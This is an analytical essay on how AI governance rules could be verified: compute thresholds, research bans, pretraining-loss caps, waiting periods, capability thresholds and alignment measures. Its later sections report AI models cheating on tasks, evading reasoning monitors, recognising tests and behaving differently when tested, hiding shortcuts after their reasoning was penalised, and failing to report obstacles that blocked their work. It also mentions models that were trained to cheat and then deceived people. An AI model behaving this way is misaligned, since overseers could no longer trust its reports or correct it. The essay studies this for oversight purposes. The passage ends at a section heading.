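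In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) took Anthropic's figures as bad news for any agreement that relies on checking computation, since unmonitored chips may soon be enough to train a dangerous model. Another user replied that "most" does not rule out the largest Claude models having used more than 10^26. Both points are fair. The disclosure also shows how poorly outsiders can estimate a rival's secret computation, even when the rival is a company whose products anyone can buy and test.

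A cap on individual training runs would also leave most of a company's computation unrestricted. At the speed assumed earlier, 10^26 operations take about 28 million H100-hours, which would cost about $84 million at an assumed price of $3 an hour. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending on computation and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Such a run would use less than 1 percent of that, leaving the rest for serving customers and for experiments that make the next run more efficient.

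In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker argued that the relationship between computation and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Some smaller models were already outperforming larger ones, and developers could improve a finished model with little additional training computation by giving it better data, tools or more time to work on each answer. A threshold set one year would therefore be a poor guide to risk the next. Hooker suggested thresholds that change as the field does and an index that combines computation with other indicators of risk.

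In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler recommended using thresholds as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. They did not think thresholds should determine what a developer must then do to make a model safe. More computation generally produces a more capable model, and a developer can estimate the total before training starts, when no other measure of the model exists. Outsiders can in principle check the total, and a threshold spares small developers.

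Hooker's objection has grown stronger since 2024, and it weakens the case for a cap more than the case for a filter. A regulator who finds that a filter missed a model can lower the threshold or, in Europe, designate the model individually. To lower a cap, two rival governments would have to negotiate a new number, and whichever had the more efficient developers would gain by delaying. Scher and colleagues concede that they would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Some people think a better proxy is how well a model predicts text, since this also reflects gains in efficiency. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes this view from someone at the AI evaluation organization METR.

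### Why the draft also bans research

If better methods keep making training six times more efficient each year, a run of 10^24 operations will match one of today's 10^26 runs in about two years and seven months. If the gain is threefold a year, it will take a little over four years. The MIRI draft is meant to last for decades if necessary, so MIRI reluctantly extended it to the research that produces these gains.

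Scher and colleagues worry about sudden jumps as well as steady progress. The *transformer*, the design behind most modern language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of normal progress. Researchers might also find an approach to AI that needs few specialized chips, in which case limits on chips would not help.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a variant of the same draft, names five kinds of restricted research:

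- better methods for creating the most advanced models
- ways to train a model on scattered or ordinary computers
- approaches to AI other than machine learning
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

The treaty's technical staff would classify each activity as either banned or merely monitored.

MIRI's *Summary* of the main draft describes restrictions on methods that would "significantly increase" a model's abilities toward superintelligence or "dramatically reduce" the computation required. Applying these restrictions takes judgment because neither phrase specifies a measurable amount, and because someone would have to predict what a line of research will lead to before anyone has done it. For example, an engineer who improves the training of a program that reads X-rays may have found a method that works equally well for chatbots. Because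 the draft permits narrow medical tools, the engineer and a rival government could honestly disagree about whether the work broke the rules.

Negotiators could try to define the words numerically, as the SALT delegations did for "significant" changes to silos. For example, they might ban any method that halves the computation needed to reach a fixed score on a fixed test. But researchers would learn whether a method broke this rule only by testing it, and by then they would have the method. Davidson's point about scale raises another problem, because a method that looks unimportant in a small permitted experiment might have a large effect in a large run.

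The draft makes part of the ban closer to a rule. Under the draft, technical staff keep a list of approved techniques, and any training run above 10^22 operations may use only those. Inspectors compare the developer's code with the list, so they don't have to judge how much a technique might help. Someone still has to decide which techniques to approve and whether a small variation on an approved technique counts as a new one.

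No such list can control what researchers discuss or work out on paper. To check the rest of the ban, inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors inside some organizations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Even a perfect record of where those people work would not show what they were thinking about. The ban also depends on how a staff division interprets it. The division would answer researchers' questions about what the ban covers and could propose moving its boundaries as the field changed. The drafters cite as a precedent the American "born secret" doctrine, which classifies some information about nuclear weapons from the moment it exists. That doctrine applies within one country, whose own officials decide what it covers.

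| Question | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | MIRI ban on training | MIRI ban on research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is covered? | General-purpose models | The largest general models | Every training run | Methods for building advanced AI, and AI chips |
| What is measured? | Computation, unless the developer rebuts the presumption | Computation, including later training | Computation in one run | Whether work would improve AI "significantly" |
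| How much error is tolerated? | 30 percent in the developer's estimate | None stated | None stated | No unit, so no margin |
| Who declares a breach? | The European Commission | The state's attorney general | A council where the United States and China each have a veto | The same council, after staff interpret the ban |
| What follows from it? | Fines for neglecting the extra duties | Fines of up to $1 million a violation | More monitoring, loss of chips, sanctions or, at worst, military action | The same |

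Dean and Larsen's proposal would slow research by measuring and limiting the computation that companies use for it. Each company would record what every chip was doing, publish the share of computation that went to each kind of work, and let an independent auditor check the figures. In their example, 64 percent of a company's computation goes to making models more capable and 19 percent to serving customers. In their blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean estimate that limiting the share for making models more capable to 15 percent from January 2027 would delay the start of explosive AI self-improvement by a year.

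A percentage is easier to argue about than "dramatically reduce", and the proposal needs no list of forbidden ideas. But the auditor still has to decide which work counts as safety research. An experiment that teaches a model to follow instructions more reliably could qualify, though it would also make the model more useful, and the company would classify it first.

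## The proposal to cap pretraining loss, and waiting periods

Limits on computation become less effective as training methods improve, and limits on research depend on someone's view of which work counts. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested an approach that might avoid both problems, in which AI companies would agree on how well a model may predict text at the end of pretraining. A company would reach that limit whether it bought more chips or found a better method. Twelve days later Anthropic published its own measurements and argued that this measure alone would make a poor limit.

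### One number for how well a model predicts

A language model handles text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. At each point it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Testers run it on *held-out* text, meaning text that its developer kept out of training, and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N,

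loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

perplexity = e^loss.

Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The logarithms are −0.69, −1.39 and −2.08, so the loss is 1.39 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as someone choosing between four equally likely options. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. The loss is the logarithm of the perplexity, so researchers also call it "log-perplexity".

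Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that a model's intelligence comes mainly from learning to predict a huge body of text, and that later techniques mostly make use of that intelligence. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) gave the idea some earlier support in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, which found that models with the same pretraining loss performed alike even if they differed in size and amount of training data. This makes loss more useful as a proxy for capability, because how a developer reaches a given loss matters little.

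OpenAI measured thirteen of its models, starting with GPT-3.5 from 2022, on the same set of its own code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, at about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. With natural logarithms, the drop from 0.99 to 0.76 means perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

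Pachocki expected further "transformative" abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he did not know what they would be. He also expected models to get better at recognising tests and present auditing methods to become less effective. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes his proposal that developers commit to "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross the first limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the monitors that now read a model's written reasoning. Further limits would work the same way.

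The limit would be a rule, but the condition for lifting it would be a legal standard until someone wrote down what the successor had to do. A company that wanted to train a stronger model could announce that its new monitor met the milestone, and its competitors would have to accept or dispute that. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that Pachocki's post doesn't say who would decide.

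On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took the idea further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, calling for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". Companies would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability, and perplexity was the suggested measure, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Altman added that the limits could rise "as confidence in safety measures increases and as human capabilities grow".

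Confidence and human capability have no units of measurement, so if a limit moved with them, someone would have to judge each change. Loss can be measured, but nobody knows which loss corresponds to a given advantage over people. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale.

### Seven times faster, perhaps

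*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation organization METR, plots OpenAI's loss figures by release date and fits two straight lines to them, leaving out an unreleased internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast.

The difference in rates matters a great deal to anyone setting a cap. A model would go from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months at the new rate, but in about two years and nine months at the old one. A measurement error of 0.01 in the loss now equals about three weeks of progress, down from more than five months before 2026.

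Cotra and colleagues asked for more data to help interpret the break, and others have offered less dramatic explanations. In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, gw (2026) argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied its accumulated research and unused computing power all at once. Brockman had described a model from about March 2026 in similar terms. If this is right, the recent rate partly reflects catching up and may not last.

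The philosopher Toby Ord suspected the shape of the curve was an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubted this, but noted that OpenAI had conceded its held-out set was small. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for the change.

Another puzzle is that two broad indexes of what finished models can do show no matching break. In a note of 5 December, METR researchers hypothesized that models differ in how well they use additional output, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. Until someone settles the question, a negotiator can't assume that a given fall in loss brings the same gain in ability as it did two years ago.

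### Two companies, two rulers

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, answered Pachocki on 4 December by publishing the loss curve of the Claude models. As Faisal (2026) explained in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, the heights of the two companies' curves can't be compared, only their shapes, because each company uses its own test data and units.

The units differ because the companies divide text differently. Davidmanheim objected that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token and would make its models look closer to any fixed limit. To see how large the effect can be, suppose two models predict the same 1,000-word passage equally well, so the logarithms add up to −1,000 for each.

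| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the passage | 1,250 | 1,600 |
| Loss per token | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Under a cap that forbids anything below 0.70 | Complies | Breaks it |
| Loss per character (6,000 characters) | 0.17 | 0.17 |

A shared test set would remove the difference in data, and measuring loss per character instead of per token would remove the difference in units. Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could make such a set fairly easily. The choice of text would still favour someone, because a model trained mainly on code will predict code better than novels. Under a cap, each company would also benefit from a test on which its model did badly.

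A loss cap gives a company a reason to score badly on the test. If it obtained the test text, it would train its model to predict that text poorly, whereas with an ordinary exam it would train the model to answer the questions. The third party would therefore have to keep the text secret and run the test itself, which requires access to a raw model that the company guards as one of its most valuable secrets.

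### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He gave three reasons why it is a flawed basis for a limit.

Pretraining loss is fixed before reinforcement learning begins, so it can't reflect anything a model gains afterwards. As evidence, Kaplan compared OpenAI models by loss and by Anthropic's internal index of overall ability. The index scores come from a Chinese news report, *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (凤凰网科技, 2026), and the losses from a Chinese commentary, *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026).

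| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss cap of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet, the loss hardly changed while the capability score rose from 130 to 140. Pachocki had listed this weakness, which is why his limits would include "other measurements", but he did not specify which ones.

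Kaplan's next objection is that a company could easily raise its model's measured loss without making the model weaker. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. If a model gives zero probability to a token that then appears, its loss is infinite. A subtler version might go unnoticed. Suppose one token in a thousand contains a Z, and the developer trains the model to give those tokens a probability of e^−100. This adds about 0.1 to the average loss, so a model at 0.70 would measure 0.80, and users would lose almost nothing.

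A company under a loss cap would want its model to look less capable than it is, much as Volkswagen programmed its cars to look cleaner than they were. Larsen and colleagues propose that auditors read the training code and data, and run extra training to bring out abilities the company had suppressed. But auditors and the company could still disagree in good faith. A developer might train its model to predict several tokens at once, or divide text into tokens in an unusual way, because that works better. Either method would also raise the measured loss, and someone would have to decide whether the developer was gaming the cap.

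Finally, Kaplan argued that a cap on pretraining alone would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. A model trained on rewards can learn to collect them in ways its developers did not intend. Anthropic does this training in thousands of simulated tasks, called *environments*, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. The commentary that gives the loss figures also cites 2025 Anthropic research in which models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring.

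This objection is the most serious because it implies that the cap could increase the danger even if everybody obeyed it. How strong it is depends on how far reinforcement learning can go without better pretraining. Larsen and colleagues think later training could plausibly turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher, which would make the cap easy to get around.

They still favour a cap, and see the gap as a reason to add other limits. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the cap held and store them unused, and that thieves might steal them. Once the parties raised the cap, or one company broke it, progress could jump most of the way back to the old trend. To prevent this, they would also limit research into pretraining methods, which brings back the problem of deciding what counts as such research.

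### What Kaplan would measure instead

Before Anthropic published its curve, Mowshowitz had complained that the company preferred tests of capability but had not named a concrete metric. Kaplan's answer was to track three things alongside loss: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

These measures are closer to what the parties fear, but they leave more room for argument. An overall score depends on which tests go into the index, and Anthropic's index is internal. The result of a monitoring test depends on how hard the testers push the model to hide something. Measuring a speed-up in research requires an estimate of how fast the work would have gone without AI. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also wants more attention to AI's share of development work and to the quality of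 monitoring, at least as much as the usual performance measures get.

The company that proposed using loss chose a number that is fairly easy to check but can be misleading. Its rival suggested better indicators that are harder to quantify. Neither has proposed a figure at which anyone must stop. Kaplan did say he was eager to work on shared measures, and the two companies have published data that AI developers normally keep from each other.

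### Waiting before a model helps to build the next

Kaplan also suggested combining his measures with a waiting period, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed a few days earlier. A waiting period applies no matter which stage of training made the model stronger, and the parties do not need to agree on how to measure its ability.

Amodei (2026) had set out his reasons in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and he thought this *recursive self-improvement* could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The OpenAI models' attack on Hugging Face also alarmed him. He defined "pacing" as companies taking enough time to align and safeguard their models, with outsiders to confirm it, and said that it did not mean halting training. He wrote that some kinds of coordination between companies would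 be legally difficult, so they would need government support.

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. The speed limit would require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself. It also postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, mainly to improve security and alignment, according to *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026).

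Measuring a 14-day wait takes no judgment, but the parties have to agree on when it starts. Developers save many versions of a model during training and keep adjusting it after release. If the wait started at the end of pretraining, much of it could pass before reinforcement learning gave the model its most worrying abilities. Public release has a clear date, but some models are never released publicly. Depending on the wording, the rule could let a company use such a model immediately or bar the company from ever using it.

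START's negotiators faced a similar problem with half-built silos and chose dated events that both sides could recognise. An AI agreement could start the waiting period when the developer gives an outside evaluator a digital fingerprint of the model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model. Every small repair would then restart the waiting period, so the parties could exempt changes that use less than, say, 1 percent of the original training computation.

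Defining "use" is harder. A new model that writes the training code for its successor is clearly helping to improve it. Other cases are less clear. The model might grade another model's answers, explain an error message to an engineer who works on training, or help safety researchers find a flaw whose repair makes the next model better. A developer could honestly classify these cases differently from a rival's inspectors.

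The parties could avoid most of this by regulating access instead of purpose, much as the ABM Treaty regulated where radars could be built. During the waiting period, only a named team of testers could run the model, and any logged use by anyone else would be a breach. The company would lose 60 to 90 days of ordinary internal use, including harmless work, and a rival would need some assurance that the logs were complete.

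| Question | Loss cap | Waiting period |
|---|---|---|
| What is covered? | Models at the end of pretraining | New frontier models that could help build later ones |
| What is measured? | Loss on a shared text that nobody has yet chosen | Days since an event that the parties must specify |
| How much error is tolerated? | None stated | None needed, once the starting event is clear |
| Who declares a breach? | Nobody named | Anthropic itself, for its own 14 days |
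| What follows from it? | No agreed penalty | No agreed penalty |

### What the time buys

A waiting period gives testers a chance to find a dangerous fault before the faulty model is used to develop its successor. It also slows the cycle of self-improvement, but by less than the length of the wait, because researchers keep using the previous model.

| Wait | Age of the newest model that researchers may use | Average age |
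|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 60 days | 30 days |
| 14 days | 14 to 74 days | 44 days |
| 90 days | 90 to 150 days | 120 days |

A 14-day wait leaves researchers without the newest model about a quarter of the time, and a 90-day wait keeps them at least one generation behind at all times. The wait slows them more when each model is a bigger improvement on the last, but bigger improvements also make the wait more useful. At the rate METR measured for 2026, loss improves as much in 90 days as it previously did in about 21 months.

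The AI Futures Project's main worry about a loss cap also applies to a waiting period. Larsen and colleagues note that delaying deployment builds up unused capability, just as a loss cap builds up unused methods, and that the company can exploit this capability when the delay ends. They consider such a backlog harmful overall only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained. An American law could impose the same wait on every American developer but not on Chinese ones, and a model's use inside a company is much harder to observe from abroad than a missile silo.

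A fixed wait also ends on schedule, whatever the testers have found. If they discover on the tenth day that the model sabotages its monitors, the rule alone would let the company start using it on the fifteenth. An agreement could let the testers extend the wait, but then it would have to specify who decides whether a result is bad enough to justify that.

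## Judging whether a model is dangerous or safe

A tester who finds something worrying in a new model has to decide how much it matters. AI companies already do this by comparing their models with *capability thresholds*, which describe abilities that call for stronger precautions. Most of these thresholds are defined in words rather than numbers. In 2026, people who had seen much of the same evidence disagreed about whether a company had crossed one.

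### A threshold at twice the speed

One of Anthropic's thresholds sets a number for how much AI speeds up the company's own research, the trend that led Amodei to call for pacing. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarised the version in force since July. Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. AI, rather than growth in computing power, must also be a plausible cause of the speedup.

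In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of 2, the company's own threshold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company was less certain in the private version of the report. Its central estimate was just below 2, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a speed-up above 2 plausible. METR staff, who read the private version, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both phrases are true of 1.97, but readers of the public version would not learn from "less than two" that the company may have reached its threshold.

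METR then made its own estimate. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on unreleased models. They compared progress since October 2025 with progress between March 2024 and October 2025, using an index of test scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the results.

| How METR calculated it | Speed compared with the earlier period |
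|---|---|
| Main estimate, Anthropic's models | 1.9 |
| 95 percent confidence interval for that estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

An accuser could honestly choose 2.9 and a defendant 1.1. METR estimated about 2, for well-specified tasks only, and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. Anthropic's threshold refers to overall progress, including messier work that the index does not test. Outsiders who could see only released models would have had a weaker case. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought the public scores could be read as one sudden jump followed by progress at the old rate, but that the internal models ruled this out.

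Negotiators would also have to say what is going twice as fast. If better methods normally supply a share s of the improvement in models, and computation supplies the rest and keeps growing as before, then doubling the overall rate requires methods to improve

1 + 1 ÷ s

times as fast. Cotra puts this at about 2.5 to 3 times, which corresponds to a share between one-half and two-thirds. Researchers also need computation for experiments, so their own work must speed up by more still. If labour and experiments matter equally, the labour speed-up is roughly the square of the improvement in methods. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3 in methods, which gives 4 to 9 in labour, and guesses that the figure is now about 10 because the easiest discoveries go first. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12. An agreement that limited AI's contribution to "a factor of 2" would therefore mean something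 quite different for models than for researchers.

The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish than its rate. Lorica (2026) reported in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's staff were confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain it. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. In May, METR (2026) had concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its finding of low risk, partly because the report measured AI's contribution with a staff survey that had a small sample and coarse questions.

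### The evidence behind the estimate

Anthropic had the right to redact confidential material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that the company had removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The trade-off between transparency and security is severe here, because a detailed account of how Anthropic doubled its pace would help a competitor do the same. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full evidence, which would inform the US government, but the Chinese government would still have to trust METR's assessment.

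Publishing all the evidence would not have settled the disagreement. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. According to Brinsa, most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment thought progress was about twice as fast, which implies that some did not.

The same evidence also led to different verdicts on the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but saw only the public version of the assessment, read it as showing that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Early in November, Anthropic wrote in a filing for its planned sale of shares that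 it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it amended the filing to say it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. It added that it was not relying on what it had observed from current models.

Expectation is a sensible trigger for a company that wants to warn itself early, but it is weak between rivals because a government that did not want to slow down could report lower expectations, and no inspector could check them. Anthropic also decides the consequences of meeting this threshold in its own policy, and it rewrote the threshold between its February and August risk reports (Anthropic, *Risk Report*, 2026).

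### From test scores to a verdict on weapons

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one concerns help with weapons that already exist, and the higher one concerns help with novel ones. A company usually gets from test results to a verdict in four steps:

1. It describes the danger in words, such as "significant help" to someone who wants to make a weapon.
2. It chooses safer stand-ins for weapons work, such as written questions, planning exercises and trials with volunteers.
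3. It decides which scores would be worrying.
4. Senior staff weigh the scores against everything else they know and decide whether the model has crossed the threshold.

The clearest evidence comes from trials in which some volunteers use AI and others do not. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either AI models or only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. In the cell-growing task, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the other group, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

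This trial does not establish that AI gives novices no meaningful help, though an official could read it that way. With only nine successes in total, Hong and colleagues could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. The trial also tested models from mid-2025. Trials take months to run and analyse, so they nearly always describe models that developers have since replaced. Evidence for the higher threshold is even less direct, because nobody can responsibly ask volunteers to invent a new weapon.

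In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, though it already treated an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, as having reached the lower one. Mowshowitz agreed with the judgment about Mythos 5.2 in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

Tests rarely settle whether a model is dangerous, so the verdict often depends on what the company does when it is unsure. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the lower threshold, though it had not confirmed this. If a rule requires safeguards unless the developer proves they are unnecessary, someone must still decide what counts as proof, but the developer no longer benefits when that decision is delayed.

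Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. A security commentary on the August report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from existing types of weapon after finding an eleven-month gap in its misuse filters. The models had not changed in that time, but Anthropic had learned that they were less protected than it had thought.

Testers are running out of tests hard enough to measure models' research ability. In June, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on its ability. By August, Anthropic's best tests had stopped distinguishing between strong models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues also warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these abilities were getting harder to measure. When a model passes every test, testers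 learn only the minimum it can do.

Governments have no agreed scale to replace the companies' tests. In June the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, found that a proposed American framework relied on evaluation methods that did not yet exist, including ways to measure self-improvement and loss of control. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House reviewed its own evaluation framework with the leading companies in August but declined to publish it. A foreign government can't adopt a secret method or check the verdicts it produces.

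### What a low cheating rate would prove

*Alignment* means that a model does what its developers and users intend, even when it could get away with something else. The closest thing to an alignment score is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), which the security startup Gray Swan published in December. The tracker tested AI agents in 25 scenarios and reported how often each model cheated on its task.

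| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Differences this large are useful to a buyer, and Google's two models show that a developer's name is a poor guide to how a model behaves. Rivals might be tempted to turn the tracker into a rule, such as "no model that cheats in more than 5 percent of runs", which two of the five models would pass.

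If testers run all 25 scenarios equally often, a model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the others would score 4 percent and pass. A model that cheated occasionally in all of them could get the same score, but only the first model has a specific and predictable fault, which might be in the scenario that matters most. A model that passes could also cheat many times in wide use, because cheating in 0.8 percent of ordinary tasks would mean cheating 8,000 times in a million.

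The worst behaviour may be too rare for any practical test to find. To be 95 percent confident that a model misbehaves in no more than a fraction p of runs, testers need about 3 ÷ p runs with no misbehaviour. Ruling out a sabotage rate above one in 100,000 with the same confidence would take about 300,000 such runs, each in a situation where the model had a real opportunity to commit sabotage.

Someone also has to choose which kinds of misbehaviour count. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI reported that its new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra had, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Whether the new models are better or worse aligned depends on how much weight a judge gives each fault.

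### Models that recognise a test

A language model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, unlike Volkswagen's cars, which engineers programmed to detect emissions tests. Researchers call this ability *evaluation awareness*. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), records more signs than before that the model knew it was being tested. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The same model cheated least in Gray Swan's scenarios. Its low rate may be genuine, but a rival could reasonably ask how it behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it.

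Testers mostly notice evaluation awareness when a model writes in its reasoning that a scenario looks artificial, so they are likely to miss a model that suspects a test but does not write it down. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers studied Claude Sonnet 4.5 more directly by suppressing the internal activity that accompanied its recognition of tests. The model then misbehaved more often in some tests. Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

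Developers can easily lose the evidence in a model's written reasoning, as a mistake at Google showed. During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) reports that the number of shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61 percent, while the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Anyone counting only admissions would have recorded a great improvement. Google cited the episode as a reason not to penalise what a model writes while reasoning.

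An agreement that punished developers for their models' alarming reasoning would give them a motive to repeat Google's accident on purpose. Negotiators could instead forbid developers to train on any of their models' reasoning. Inspectors could check this from the training code, so the ban would be much closer to a rule than "no deceptive models". The ban would need a provision for honest accidents, perhaps a duty to report them within a fixed number of days.

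| Question | Research speed-up | Biology threshold | A 5 percent limit on cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is covered? | "Overall" progress, including work that is hard to test | Help with existing weapons, or with novel ones | Behaviour in the scenarios the testers chose |
| What is measured? | Growth in test scores, against a past period | Performance on safer stand-ins for weapons work | Share of runs in which the model cheats |
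| How much error is tolerated? | None stated, though the estimate ranges from 1.5 to 2.8 | None stated | A margin the parties could set |
| Who declares a breach? | Anthropic | The developer | Nobody named |
| What follows from it? | Steps in Anthropic's own policy | Stronger safeguards under the developer's own policy | No agreed penalty |

### Four layers and no pass mark

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reproduces the four layers of control that the companies accepted:

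- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, including whether they break into other systems
- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses them
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people.

The outside evaluator assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended", but the company decides what they are intended to do, much as a manufacturer under Common Criteria writes the security target for its own product. An evaluator could therefore truthfully report that weak controls were working as intended. None of the four layers sets a level of danger at which a company must stop.

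The Accord creates no legal duties, and no Chinese company signed it. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies agreed to meet regularly to work out standards, and the text allows for legislation later. Amodei called the Accord only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

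"Independent" also needs a definition. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who audits the AI auditors. She runs a company that sells AI audits, so she would gain from a formal accreditation system, but someone still has to decide which evaluators are competent.

### Evaluators inside the company

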